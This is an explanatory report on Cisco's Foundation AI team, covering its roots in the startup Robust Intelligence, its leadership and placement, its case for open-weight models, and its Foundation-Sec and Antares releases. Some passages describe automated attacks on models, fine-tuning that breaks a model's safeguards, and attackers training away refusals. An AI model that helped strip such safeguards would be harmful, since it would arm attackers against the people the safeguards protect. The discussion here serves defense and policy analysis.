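# Cisco's Foundation AI team: its formation, leadership and mission

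## Where did Foundation AI come from?

Foundation AI is a research and engineering group at Cisco, the American networking company. It builds AI models and tools for cybersecurity and gives most of them away. Cisco announced the group on April 28, 2025, at the RSA Conference, a security-industry gathering in San Francisco. Cisco formed it around the staff of Robust Intelligence, an AI security startup it had bought the year before. The group's latest release came on December 2, 2026, when *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) introduced an open benchmark (a standard test) for AI agents that analyze, attack, defend and repair computer systems.

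### Some terms

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples and can then answer questions, summarize documents or write code. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Foundation AI's first model, Foundation-Sec-8B, has 8 billion parameters. The team made it by training a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on more text about security. Meta also publishes a version with 70 billion parameters.

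When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and adjust it, but the training data and code may stay private. Strictly, an "open-source" model also includes the code and other material an outsider would need to rebuild it. Cisco's launch-day post, *Foundation-sec-8b*, described the model as open-weight. The company released the weights and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) and said it planned to open the training pipeline later. In a press release the same day, Cisco (2025) called the model "open-source", but under the strict definition "open-weight" is the correct term.

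Many of the group's intended users work in a security operations center (SOC), where staff monitor an organization's systems and investigate alerts. The volume of alerts is the main reason people want to automate this work. In TechTarget's *Cisco, former Google, Meta experts train cybersecurity LLM*, a consultant cited estimates from two startups. Panther estimated that an average SOC receives more than 4,000 alerts a day, and Dropzone AI that a human analyst spends 20 to 40 minutes on each. Even at 20 minutes per alert, that is over 1,300 hours of work a day. Both startups sell to SOCs and have an incentive to give high estimates, but even a fraction of that work would be more than most SOCs could handle.

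Foundation AI's history began with security for AI and moved to AI for security. Security for AI means protecting AI systems from attack and error, for instance by keeping a company's chatbot from leaking customer records. AI for security means using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts or finding flaws in code. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, named both as priorities in a keynote at the 2025 conference, according to Converge Digest's *Cisco Launches Open Source Cybersecurity AI Model* (2025). Robust Intelligence worked on security for AI. Foundation AI's language models are AI for security, although Cisco also lists tools for checking other people's AI models among the group's work.

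### Robust Intelligence

Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI* gives the fullest history of the startup. Sequoia Capital, the startup's first investor, published the profile after the sale to Cisco. In it, Yaron Singer, the co-founder and chief executive, traces the idea to a doctorate at Berkeley and an earlier startup, Bidwave, which used algorithms to set pay for people who posted advertisements on social media. The system kept producing wrong answers, and Singer concluded that an algorithm is fragile whenever it takes a model's predictions as input.

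Singer's example is a route planner that uses machine learning to estimate how long each stretch of road will take, then runs an algorithm to find the fastest path based on those estimates. The algorithm treats the estimates as true and doesn't correct errors in them, so it can work perfectly and still send the driver on a slower route.

Singer joined Harvard in 2013 and worked on the mathematics of this problem, trying to prove that machine learning cannot work in some cases. In *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Israeli business paper Calcalist, Singer said many researchers at first refused to accept the results. Kojin Oshiba, an undergraduate who had special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar, co-wrote several papers with him. The two founded Robust Intelligence in the summer of 2019. They were betting that companies would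 hand more decisions to AI and that someone would have to secure it.

Customers were slow to sign up. In late 2019 JPMorgan Chase turned down a pilot after one of its engineers judged that the bank didn't need such a product. The founders made their first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, when they had only a mock-up made in a design program. They hoped the contract negotiation would last long enough for the engineers to build the product. Three months before the delivery date, seven of the twelve staff left. Warner writes that they were discouraged at having won one customer in a year and a half. Singer and Oshiba considered returning the investors' money but decided against it, and they shipped on time with a team of five.

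That story conflicts somewhat with trade press coverage from when the startup announced its first $14 million in funding. *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m*, published by Global Venturing, reported that it had 15 employees and 10 clients. The ten may have included companies on unpaid trials. Warner's account is more detailed, but it is a story of near-failure and recovery told years later on an investor's website. The later growth is easier to establish. In *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million*, Shulman (2021) reported a new funding round led by the investment firms Tiger Global and Sequoia, a staff of about 50 developers, and dozens of clients, including PayPal.

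### What the "AI firewall" did

The product worked in two stages, according to Robust Intelligence's customer documentation, *Product Overview*. Before a company deployed a model, the software ran hundreds of automated tests on it. Many of these altered the model's inputs slightly and recorded how its outputs changed. Each test produced a severity score that combined how much a failure hurt the model's performance with how often the conditions for it appeared in the data, so a serious but rare flaw could rank below a milder, more common one.

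Once the model was running, the firewall inspected incoming data and could flag a suspect record, block it or fill in a corrected value. The software set up the firewall using the results of the earlier tests, so each model was protected against the particular errors it had shown. It also ran the same tests repeatedly on batches of live data, to catch a model whose accuracy was slipping because the live data no longer resembled its training data.

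Most of the errors were mundane. Singer described to Calcalist an insurance model that expects a customer's age but receives the birth year 1985, so it prices a policy for someone 1,985 years old. A model trained on airfares in dollars would make similar errors if given prices in yen. In its 2021 funding announcement, Robust Intelligence described fraud-detection models that gave entirely different results depending on whether one field was in capital letters. Singer also said in hindsight that the firewall could have caught the pricing failure that led the property company Zillow to close its home-buying business, though the startup did not protect Zillow's system. Zillow's models were built on data from before the pandemic but were setting prices during it.

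None of these cases involves an attacker. Warner notes that Expedia's head of data science valued the product for quality assurance perhaps even more than for security. The early company was largely a testing business, and its expertise was in finding inputs that make a model fail.

### The turn to language models

Until then the startup had protected predictive AI, models that return a number or a category, such as the chance that a customer will book a hotel room. In January 2023 a client that had nearly signed a seven-figure contract called Singer. The client's chief executive had returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the main topic was large language models, and now doubted that the startup's product was still relevant. Other customers also froze their spending. Oshiba led a team of two engineers that had six weeks to build a working firewall for generative AI, and the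 company then released a new version every six weeks. Within six months everyone at the company was working on language models.

Chatbots posed a new technical problem. A predictive model takes inputs of a known kind, so software can check whether a new record resembles earlier ones. A chatbot accepts any text and can write almost anything in reply. The new firewall therefore had to check traffic in both directions, as described in *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, a Harvard Magazine article by a former employee of the startup. The firewall screened users' messages for attempts to manipulate the model, and screened the model's replies for private data or harmful content.

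Testing and protection remained linked after the change. Robust Intelligence's product page *Protect your AI applications* described software that automatically generates attacks on a customer's model and uses the failures it finds to set the firewall's rules. The page is marketing, and it claims the best performance of any such product without providing a comparison.

The first paying customer for the new version was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference. A trial there revealed a problem with fine-tuning, which means training a general-purpose model further on a company's own data. Companies were doing this to make models cheaper and more accurate, but it also exposed the models to new security risks. Cisco's page about the startup still features research on how fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards. The problem bears on the team's later work, since Foundation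 AI now publishes models that it encourages security teams to fine-tune.

### The sale to Cisco

Cisco already knew Robust Intelligence well when it bought the startup. *Robust Intelligence*, a page from Cisco's venture arm, Cisco Investments, lists Cisco as a customer. The venture arm had also invested in the startup a couple of years before the sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). Singer told Warner that language models were growing faster than a startup could, and that the company had received three other offers before Cisco's.

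Harvard Magazine dates the acquisition to August 2024, while Cisco's page about the startup dates it to October. Cisco announced the deal on August 26. The best evidence for when it was completed is a note Cisco added to the top of that announcement, *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024): "September 24, 2024 Update: We have completed the acquisition". Cisco does not explain the October date.

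The price is less certain. Warner reports a bid of $400 million, while SiliconANGLE wrote at the time that the price was undisclosed. In its filing for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2024, Cisco reported $225 million in total purchase consideration for all the acquisitions it completed that quarter. According to its results for the quarter (Cisco, 2024), those acquisitions were Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor, which made security software for cloud applications. Cisco's recorded purchase price for Robust Intelligence must therefore be below $225 million.

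Warner's $400 million figure could still be accurate if at least $175 million of it was retention pay or something else outside the purchase price. Cisco accounts separately for money it promises to employees of acquired companies on condition that they stay. It recorded $297 million of acquisition-related pay in that quarter, without a breakdown by company. An amount that large outside the purchase price is possible for a company whose main asset was its researchers, but nothing in the filing confirms it.

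In its August announcement, Cisco presented the purchase almost entirely as a way to secure AI. It planned to build the startup's checks into its own networking and security products to inspect customers' AI traffic, and that work led to a commercial product called AI Defense. Cisco did not mention training a language model for security analysts.

### Six months of work, and the launch

The team worked on that project over the following winter. In its post introducing the group, Cisco wrote that the team had been at work "for the past six months, since the acquisition". The work left few public traces. In the spring of 2025, the group's page on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, listed five members and one small test model, last updated on March 11. The model's name refers to a new tokenizer, and it was built to fill in missing words, so it looks like an experiment with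 components rather than an early version of Foundation-Sec-8B.

The team also decided during those months that existing benchmarks missed much of what security staff do, such as reading threat reports, analyzing malicious code and sorting alerts. It began writing new ones with analysts from Cisco and Splunk, a data-analysis company Cisco had bought in 2024. Another project, closer to the startup's earlier work, scanned AI model files from public repositories for hidden malicious code and licensing problems. Cisco built the results into its endpoint and email security products.

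Cisco presented all this on April 28, 2025, but its announcements conflicted on which kind of model it had released. According to the press release, the team had "today released" the first open-source reasoning model built for security. A reasoning model works through a problem in written steps before it answers. According to the team's post, that day's release was a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning model and the benchmarks would follow "later this summer". The team's version is more trustworthy because it matches the files that people could download, and because SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch of Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning only in January 2026.

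Reporters at the conference mostly repeated the press release. Security Boulevard's *Cisco Unveils Open Source AI Reasoning Model for Cybersecurity Use Cases* (2025) wrongly describes the model released that day as a reasoning model in its title. The mistake affected how reporters judged Cisco's claim to be first, because Trend Micro, a rival security company, had already released an open model of the same size, also built on Llama. Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025) noted the resemblance but still found the claim "just about tenable", partly because Cisco seemed to have added reasoning where Trend Micro had not. TechTarget described Trend Micro's model as a reasoning model too, which would have undercut the claim even if Cisco's model had been one.

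TechTarget also corrected its account of who built the model. It first reported that Cisco had led a collaboration between companies, but Cisco clarified after publication that it had recruited engineers from Meta and Google for the project. Meta's contribution as a company was Llama, which other developers could download and build on, as Trend Micro had. Singer led the new group. After attending a session with Singer at the conference, Techzine described the group's members as mainly scientists, with some developers.

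## Who leads Foundation AI, and where does it sit within Cisco?

Amin Karbasi has led Foundation AI since at least May 2026. Yaron Singer led it at the launch in April 2025 and was still speaking for it in January 2026. The public record does not show how the leadership passed from Singer to Karbasi. The group's stated place in the company has also changed. In 2025 Cisco described it as part of its security business, but by July 2026 Karbasi was listing it under AI Software and Platform, the division that DJ Sampath runs.

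### From Singer to Karbasi

At the launch, Singer was Cisco's vice president of AI and security. Techzine described Foundation AI as one of the responsibilities of that post, so Singer's job may always have extended beyond the team.

Most of Singer's earlier career was academic. *Yaron Singer*, a short biography on the website of the analyst firm Constellation Research, lists a decade at Harvard, including a tenured chair in computer science and applied mathematics, and research posts at Microsoft and Google. His research on algorithms that fail when their inputs are wrong had led to the startup Robust Intelligence. The startup and its staff were the main things he brought to Cisco. He also did much of the work of explaining the new group to the press.

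Karbasi had been the startup's chief scientist. On his personal page, *Amin Karbasi*, he lists a doctorate from EPFL in Switzerland, a professorship at Yale and a research post at Google. He also lists early-career awards from the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force. According to an older Cisco biography, also titled *Amin Karbasi*, he had more than 150 publications and worked at Google on optimization for large models, data curation and privacy.

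The experience with data was useful because much of the work on Foundation-Sec-8B was collecting security text and discarding most of it. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) lists Karbasi last of 18 authors, just after Singer. In computer science the last place often goes to the senior researcher who directed the work, so Karbasi was probably the team's scientific head from the beginning, even though Singer had the higher title.

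The formal change seems to have happened in the first half of 2026. On January 29, SiliconANGLE quoted Singer as "vice president of AI and security at Cisco Foundation AI". In April, Cisco's blog still listed Karbasi as a senior director. By May, his personal page listed him as vice president and chief AI scientist, and as the leader of Foundation AI. He used the same title in July when he signed Cisco's announcement of Antares, the team's family of small models for finding vulnerable code.

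Those dates are approximate, because people forget to update biographies. The April version of Karbasi's biography still listed him as on leave from Yale, while his own page lists Yale as a past position and his current academic post as adjunct professor at Stanford. He could have had the new title for some time before either page changed.

Cisco does not appear to have announced a handover. Singer may have moved to another job, or he may have kept a wider role while Karbasi took over the team under him. Techzine's description of his job at the launch fits the second possibility slightly better, but it is weak evidence.

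Singer's current role is also unclear. His most recent post on Cisco's blog is the January 2026 one about the reasoning model. In August 2026 Constellation Research still listed him as Cisco's vice president of AI and security, and also as its vice president of engineering for AI. The second title could fit a wider engineering job, but biographies on other organizations' websites are often out of date. None of this is evidence that Singer has left Cisco.

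### Oshiba and the rest of the staff

Kojin Oshiba, the startup's other founder, also moved to Cisco. Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba*, a biography published by an American nonprofit, says that Oshiba sold the startup to Cisco "and now leads its AI organization". If "its" refers to Cisco, this can't mean all of Cisco's AI work, since Sampath, a senior vice president, runs the AI division. The Org's *Kojin Oshiba*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, gives a more modest title, director of engineering for AI, starting in September 2024. A director normally ranks below a vice president. Oshiba most likely leads a group of AI engineers, perhaps from the startup, but neither biography identifies the group. The technical report's affiliations list Oshiba as part of Foundation AI in April 2025.

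At least one senior member of the original team may have left. Hyrum Anderson, who had been Robust Intelligence's chief technology officer, was also an author of the 2025 report. *Stealth Startup Spy #319*, a newsletter that tracks unannounced companies, lists Anderson as a former senior director at Cisco who is now co-founding a startup, though a one-line newsletter entry is weak evidence.

The author lists seem to suggest a much larger turnover. The 2025 report lists 17 authors affiliated with Foundation AI and one, Omar Santos, from Cisco's Security and Trust Organization. The Antares announcement of July 2026, written by Karbasi, credits ten collaborators. Only Karbasi, Aman Priyanshu, Fraser Burch and Baturay Saglam appear in both. The other 13 Foundation AI authors from 2025, including Singer, Oshiba and Anderson, are not named in the announcement.

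But this does not show that 13 people left. The 2025 report introduced the team's first model, and its authors included both founders of the startup, while the Antares credits cover one later project. Someone who spent that year adapting models for Cisco's products, or who had moved to AI Defense, would have had no reason to appear in them. Being credited is not good evidence of employment either, since Saglam gave Yale as a second affiliation in 2025.

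The lists are better evidence of who is doing the team's research now. Zhuoran Yang was not an author in 2025 but later collaborated on Antares. Yang and Karbasi then signed the Sec-ACE announcement in December 2026, with Yang named first.

### Who reports to whom

In April 2025 Cisco introduced Foundation AI as "a new organization at Cisco Security". The team's Cisco web page still placed it "within Cisco Security" in March 2026. In July 2026 Karbasi signed the Antares announcement from AI Software and Platform. If these labels are accurate, the team changed divisions in the spring or early summer of 2026, at about the time Karbasi became its leader.

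"Cisco Security" may instead have been the name of a product family, and Foundation AI may have reported to Sampath for most of its existence. Cisco's *Executive Leadership Team* already listed Sampath as head of AI Software and Platform in June 2025, within weeks of Foundation AI's launch. Sampath had also written Cisco's post introducing AI Defense, a security product. Cisco has not published an organization chart that would settle the question.

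Like Singer, Sampath came to Cisco by selling it a startup. According to Cisco's *DJ Sampath*, he founded Armorblox, an AI security company that Cisco bought in 2023, and was previously vice president of engineering at StackRox, a cloud security startup that Red Hat bought. His job covers AI across Cisco's product range. In November 2025, for instance, he announced that Cisco intended to buy NeuralFabric, a Seattle company with a platform for building business AI.

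Karbasi, a vice president, may not report directly to Sampath. The division has at least one other senior vice president, Ranvir Wadera, who runs its engineering, and Karbasi could report to Wadera or to someone else. Cisco's *Ranvir Wadera* describes a career in large commercial software, including five years leading engineering for Prisma Cloud, Palo Alto Networks' cloud security product.

Sampath's reporting line almost certainly leads to Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer. In April 2026 Cisco moved its hardware group into Patel's Product Organization after the group's head, Martin Lund, left to run an AI startup. Fierce Network's *Cisco unites hardware and software under Jeetu Patel, as Martin Lund exits* described the move as putting the company's hardware and software products under a single leader, who would therefore oversee Sampath's division. Analyst Roy Chua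 told Fierce Network that Patel now had "pretty much the entire stack". Patel still held both titles in mid-November, when Narcisi (2026) interviewed him for the trade publication CRN in *Cisco’s Jeetu Patel*.

Cisco also has an Infrastructure and Security Group. Cisco's *Glasswing*, a page advertising an event on AI and infrastructure, lists Tom Gillis as the group's general manager. The researchers who train Cisco's security models now work in a different division.

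The Information, a technology news site, reported an overhaul of Cisco's security leadership that appears to predate Foundation AI. Shelly Blackburn, a sales executive who had been at Cisco for more than 22 years, resigned, and Cisco hired Raj Chopra from the security company Proofpoint as part of a restructuring. The article is undated but appears to be from 2022, when Robust Intelligence was still independent.

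### Foundation AI and AI Defense

Cisco bought the startup Robust Intelligence, which it describes as being "at the core of" both Foundation AI and AI Defense. AI Defense is a commercial product for controlling the risks of AI in the tools a company's employees use and the applications it builds. It continues the startup's work on securing AI systems, while Foundation AI's language models are designed for security work.

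The name AI Defense was also public before Foundation AI. In March 2025, a month before Foundation AI's launch, Cisco was already adding AI Defense to Security Cloud Control, the console customers use to manage their Cisco security products.

The people were less neatly divided, at least at first. In January 2025, while the team was building its first security model, Karbasi published a post on Cisco's blog about testing the safety of DeepSeek's reasoning models with automated attacks. Robust Intelligence had built its business on that kind of testing. Later that year Cisco advertised for a researcher to join Foundation AI in Tel Aviv. The advertisement, *AI Researcher*, defined the team's mission as "to secure AI transformation", which would better describe AI Defense. The name Foundation AI seems at first to have covered all the startup's researchers, including some whose work had little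 to do with security language models.

### The team's technology in Cisco's products

The team's scanning of AI model files was the first of its work to reach Cisco's customers. At the launch, the scanning was already part of Cisco's endpoint and email security products, and Cisco announced that day that it had also built it into Secure Access, which controls how staff connect to company applications.

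The language models took longer to reach production. On December 16, 2025, Cisco announced what it called the first production deployment of Foundation AI, in Identity Intelligence. This product monitors logins across a company for signs that someone has stolen an account, such as activity from an unusual place or a burst of login requests meant to wear a user down until they approve one. It emails administrators a weekly digest of the main events, which an instruction-following version of the team's 8-billion-parameter model now writes. More than two thousand customers receive the digest.

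According to Cisco, engineers at Duo, its login-security business, ran several rounds of tests on real digest data and reported the problems they found. Foundation AI then trained the model further, and the two teams wrote the prompts together. The teams tried the new digest with three customers before releasing it more widely. Foundation AI also hosts the model on Amazon's SageMaker service, so the research group now does some of the work of running a live product.

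Cisco gave several reasons for using its own model instead of "external systems such as Claude", including more predictable behavior and the freedom to tune the model. The wording suggests that the digest previously relied on an outside model, though Cisco does not name one. Cisco also says the summaries became more accurate and the pilot customers could review them faster, but it gives no figures and no comparison with Claude or any other model. The deployment is good evidence that a small in-house model is adequate for this job, but an awkward sentence in a weekly email does much less harm than a wrong decision to block a login.

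In February 2026 Cisco announced the next deployment, in which a Foundation-Sec model would write summaries for security teams working in Splunk. Both language-model deployments use the models to condense information for a person to read.

### Where Cisco uses outside models

Cisco has turned to Anthropic and OpenAI for harder problems. In spring 2026 it joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, wrote in a Cisco post that the company had been testing its own products and infrastructure with the model for some time. Cisco also has access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model for defenders, through OpenAI's Daybreak program. Cisco said in *Shields up*, its guidance for customers, that its experience with these models had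 changed what it expects from attackers in the near future.

Jason Maynard, a technology executive in Cisco's Canadian security business, wrote on Cisco's blog that the company had used several frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to scan 1.8 billion lines of its own code in eight weeks. He estimated that older methods would have taken about eight years, and put the share of false alarms below 3%. He said that software Cisco had built to direct and check the models improved the results. He also mentioned Foundation-Sec-8B and Antares as open tools that Cisco offers to others, but did not say that either was used in the scan.

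This division is roughly what one would expect. A model with a few billion parameters is cheap to run thousands of times and can run on a company's own machines, which suits summaries and other repetitive work. Finding unknown flaws in a large codebase takes a much more capable model. Antares does work on code, but it starts from a description of a known kind of weakness and searches for the files likely to contain it.

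Cisco also relies on an outside company, OpenAI, to write software. According to OpenAI (2026), its coding agent Codex wrote most of AI Defense, one of the two lines of work that Cisco built on Robust Intelligence, and writes nearly all of the product's new features. Sampath said features that would have taken several quarters now take weeks. OpenAI published these claims as a customer success story, so they probably show the work at its best.

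The relationship with OpenAI has since extended to open-source software. On November 23, 2026, Cisco (2026) and OpenAI launched Shirudo, which protects Linux computers from a newly found flaw while their owners roll out the permanent fix. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system, so administrators can add the protection without restarting the machine.

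## What is the team's mission, and why does it favor open-weight models?

Cisco has described Foundation AI's mission both as creating AI for cybersecurity and as securing AI. In its launch post, Cisco gave the mission as "to create transformational AI technology for cybersecurity applications". In a job advertisement for a researcher in San Francisco, which closed in October 2025, Cisco wrote that the mission "is to secure AI transformation", and it used the same phrase when hiring in Tel Aviv.

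The team's published work fits the launch version of the mission much better. Foundation-Sec-8B, Antares and Sec-ACE all concern AI that does security work. The main exception is scanning AI model files. GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware* describes one such project, Cerberus, which analyzes models as they arrive on Hugging Face. The San Francisco job was largely about this kind of work, though it also included building security models, so the mission statement in the advertisement describes that job better than it describes the team.

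On the team's web page, Cisco covers both kinds of work by placing the mission "at the intersection of AI and security". Press coverage has also confused the two. In January 2026 SiliconANGLE described the team's new releases as helping companies secure AI systems, but the main release was the reasoning model. In its model card (the document published alongside a model), Cisco Foundation AI recommends that model for sorting alerts, simulating attacks and helping engineers, which are all uses of AI for security.

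### Why AI had changed security so little

In the launch post, Cisco made its case for the team by arguing that AI was changing law, health care and other fields but had done much less for security, even though security products collect huge amounts of data and analysts have more work than they can handle. Cisco blamed general-purpose models not designed for security, a shortage of good training data, and old, complicated company systems that are hard to connect to anything new.

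Cisco described security products as "data troves" but also complained of a lack of data. Both can be true, because a company's logs record an enormous number of ordinary events and very few confirmed attacks, and victims often keep those attacks secret. Another difficulty, Singer told TechTarget, is that much security data is in specialized formats instead of ordinary language, and it goes out of date quickly.

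Foundation-Sec-8B directly addresses the lack of specialized models. It does less to relieve the shortage of data, because the team trained it on public text, which leaves out incidents that companies never disclose. But a customer with the weights can train the model further on its own incident records without showing them to anyone. This ability best connects the problems Cisco identified to its preference for open models. Releasing a model does little to solve the problem of old systems, since someone still has to connect the model to them.

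Cisco's claim that general-purpose models need "significant adaptation" for security work has held up less well, because the company has since used several of them to scan its own code. The claim may still be partly right, because the software Cisco built around the models improved the results.

### The case for open models

In the launch post, Cisco said it had decided that "most of the work we do in Foundation AI should be open". It compares open models with closed ones that customers can use only by sending requests to the vendor's servers. But a vendor can also sell customers a private copy to run on their own machines. This would provide several of the benefits Cisco lists, because they come from having a local copy.

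Cisco argues that security software may use language models for several steps, such as planning an investigation, summarizing the evidence and recommending a response, and that no single proprietary model is best at all of them. A team that has the weights can fine-tune a model for each step. Some vendors of closed models also offer fine-tuning, but the customer usually has to upload its data to them. This is a good reason to want the weights, but they don't have to be public for a team to fine-tune them.

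Cisco also argued that open models let a team switch to a better model when one appears. This is a weak reason, because software can switch between closed models too, often with only small changes. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line tool that can connect to any model server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Adrian Sanabria, a security consultant, told TechTarget that future systems would route each task to "the most appropriate model, API or service", which could easily include closed models.

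The savings come mostly from the models' small size. Foundation-Sec-8B can run on a single Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, and a closed model of the same size would need about the same hardware. Free weights save the customer a license fee, but not the cost of hardware. Sanabria put the price of one A100 at about $8,000 and, using another company's best-case figure of three minutes per alert, estimated that one chip could process 480 alerts a day. An average SOC, with 4,000 alerts a day, would need nine chips, costing about $72,000. The estimate is rough because the timing comes from a different product, but it supports Sanabria's advice to use AI on selected alerts.

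Public weights better protect a company when a vendor withdraws a model. If the vendor retires a closed model, a company that relies on it may have to retest its whole system. Nobody can take back a copy downloaded under a permanent license, whereas a contract for a private copy can expire. The downloaded model will still go out of date. The training data for both the January 2026 reasoning model and Antares-350M ends on April 10, 2025, and Cisco Foundation AI advises users to supply newer vulnerability information separately.

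Some security organizations need a local model because their networks allow no outside service, but again a private copy would be enough. Supriti Vijay, one of the developers of Antares, argued more broadly in CX Today's *Cisco Makes the Case for Smaller AI in Enterprise Software Security* that companies weigh a model's ability against its cost and their control over sensitive code. Vijay added that frontier services can leave companies dependent on a vendor and unsure how it will use their code.

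Last, Cisco argued that open models were catching up with closed ones, citing its own models as evidence. But specialized training explains its models' performance better than openness does, and Cisco has not released the best-performing Antares model.

The benefits that require public weights go mostly to people who are not Cisco's customers. Other developers can build on a public model, as Foundation AI did with Meta's Llama and IBM's Granite. Outside researchers can test Cisco's claims. Organizations that could never negotiate a private license can also use the model. Cisco made this its main argument for releasing Antares, naming universities, nonprofits and public-sector teams.

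### What Cisco releases, and under which license

Cisco publishes the weights of the Foundation-Sec models but not their training data. For the first model, the team narrowed 200 billion tokens (short pieces of text) to the 5 billion most relevant to security, according to TechTarget. All of the text came from public sources. The technical report describes the method, but outsiders can't repeat the training exactly without the selected text.

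The later models rely more on private data. The team trained the reasoning model on a mix of public and proprietary questions and answers. For Antares, it used a proprietary collection of examples, and it used proprietary methods to choose the vulnerable codebases for the final training stage.

Cisco also seems not to have released the training code, which Cisco Foundation AI (2025) had planned to open soon after the launch. Nine months later, the model card for the reasoning model offered a technical report and a "cookbook" of usage examples, but no training code. With Antares, Cisco did release the command-line tool for running the model and the benchmark for testing it.

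Two licenses cover the Foundation-Sec models. Cisco explains in a notice accompanying the first model that Llama 3.1 remains under Meta's community license, while Cisco's own changes are under Apache 2.0, which lets people use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially. The first model's card is incomplete because it lists only Apache 2.0. Meta's license, part of which CrowdStrike reproduces in its product documentation, requires anyone who distributes a model built with Llama to begin its name with "Llama" and credit Meta, which is why Foundation-Sec-8B's formal name is Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-base-8B.

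The team built Antares on Granite, so Meta's terms don't apply to it. Its license is simply Apache 2.0.

### Could attackers use the models?

Andy Thurai, an independent analyst, raised this objection at the launch, telling TechTarget that attackers could use such a model to look for weaknesses in a company's systems and attack faster. But Thurai thought the model would mostly help companies find their own vulnerabilities, including in exercises where staff play the attackers, and pointed out that security teams already had open-source tools for this.

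The point about existing tools is fairly convincing for Foundation-Sec-8B. Kassianik and colleagues found that it matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on certain security tasks. Meta had already released that model, so attackers mainly gained a way to do the same work with less computing power. It is much harder to check whether defenders benefit more, because Cisco can't see what people do with a model after they download it.

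Cisco Foundation AI reports that its reasoning model scored 93% on HarmBench, a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, compared with about 63% for Meta's version of Llama. These refusals should stop some casual misuse, but a determined attacker could remove them by training the model further, a problem that Robust Intelligence had studied before Cisco bought it. Proper use is also hard to distinguish from improper use. Cisco rules out using the model to plan attacks on specific organizations but recommends it for writing practice attack plans, and the model can't verify who is asking.

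The objection is stronger for Antares, which the team trained to find vulnerable code. Vijay and colleagues call it "dual-use", meaning it can help attackers as well as defenders. The team gave Antares-350M no extra safety training. It instead advises users to run the model in an isolated environment and limit who has access, but these precautions don't stop an attacker from running a private copy. If, as Cisco says, Antares outperforms open models hundreds of times its size, the argument about existing tools is also weaker, because attackers could not already download something as good and as cheap to run.

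Antares would be of limited use to an attacker. It needs the source code, so its most likely targets would be open-source software or stolen code. It lists suspicious files, and Cisco did not design it to write the attack itself. Other tools were also appearing. The week before, Capital One had released VulnHunter, an AI tool that reviews code from an attacker's point of view, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting*.

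### Tighter access to Antares

Cisco released Antares more cautiously than its earlier models. In its guidance to customers, Cisco noted that other AI companies had begun restricting their most advanced models in early 2026. When Cisco released Antares-350M and Antares-1B in July, Axios reported that only users Cisco had verified as defenders would be able to download them. Sampath told Axios that Cisco had worked with US government agencies on the models' safety and release.

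Cisco gave a different impression in its own announcement, which described the models as "now available to the broader community" and did not mention vetting. The download page for Antares-350M is closer to the Axios account. Anyone can read the page, but to get the files they must give Cisco Foundation AI their contact details and wait for someone to review the request. Constantin (2026), in *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*, also described case-by-case approval. Cisco does not appear to have published the criteria it uses.

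Antares-1B has a similar restriction. On the model's page, Cisco Foundation AI helped an approved user who still couldn't download it because their software wasn't sending the right access token. The reasoning model's page has no approval form.

Most of Cisco's original case for open models still holds despite the vetting, because approved users can run Antares offline, adapt it and keep it indefinitely. But the vetting excludes people who don't want to identify themselves or whom Cisco turns down, and outside researchers now need Cisco's permission to test its claims.

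The Apache 2.0 license makes the restrictions harder to enforce. Vijay and colleagues prohibit offensive operations and unauthorized searches for vulnerabilities, but the license contains no such prohibition and lets an approved user pass the model on. Converted copies of Antares-1B already exist outside Cisco's page. The review probably deters some casual attackers and gives Cisco a record of who requested access, but Cisco can't control where the model goes after that.

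Early accounts of Antares-3B, the largest model, conflicted. Cisco's announcement described it as "coming soon", and SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that it was "due to follow". But Axios reported that Cisco was holding it back from the public and planned to build it into its own security products. The technical report published in August supports Axios's account. In it, Vijay and colleagues write that Cisco has kept the model "for internal use". "Coming soon" may have referred to the security products.

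In slides for a Japanese webinar on August 5, Cisco (2026) said it had not released the 3-billion-parameter model because of the risk of misuse. That is plausible, but the model scores only slightly higher than Antares-1B on Cisco's benchmark (0.223 against 0.209, where 1 is perfect), so withholding it keeps little from attackers. Keeping the model private also gives Cisco's products something competitors can't download, and this commercial advantage probably mattered too.

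## What has the team released, and how well do its models perform?

Foundation AI has released three versions of its 8-billion-parameter security model, two sizes of Antares, and two benchmarks, one for Antares and one for security agents in general. The models do well on the narrow tasks the team trained them for, sometimes better than much larger models. On broader tests of security knowledge, they are little or no better than the ordinary Llama model they came from. Nearly all the scores come from Cisco's own test runs.

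### How the team made Foundation-Sec-8B

Kassianik and colleagues collected security text to further train Llama 3.1-8B. They ran a web crawler that followed links from security sites, and wrote custom scrapers for good sources that the crawler couldn't easily reach. They gathered more than 4 tebibytes (over 4 trillion bytes) of raw data.

The team decided against existing collections of web text because their filters favor ordinary English prose and remove much security writing, which is full of code, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The team first tried keeping any page that contained one of about 800 security terms, but this let in too many irrelevant pages. It then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that Google's Gemini had labeled as relevant or irrelevant.

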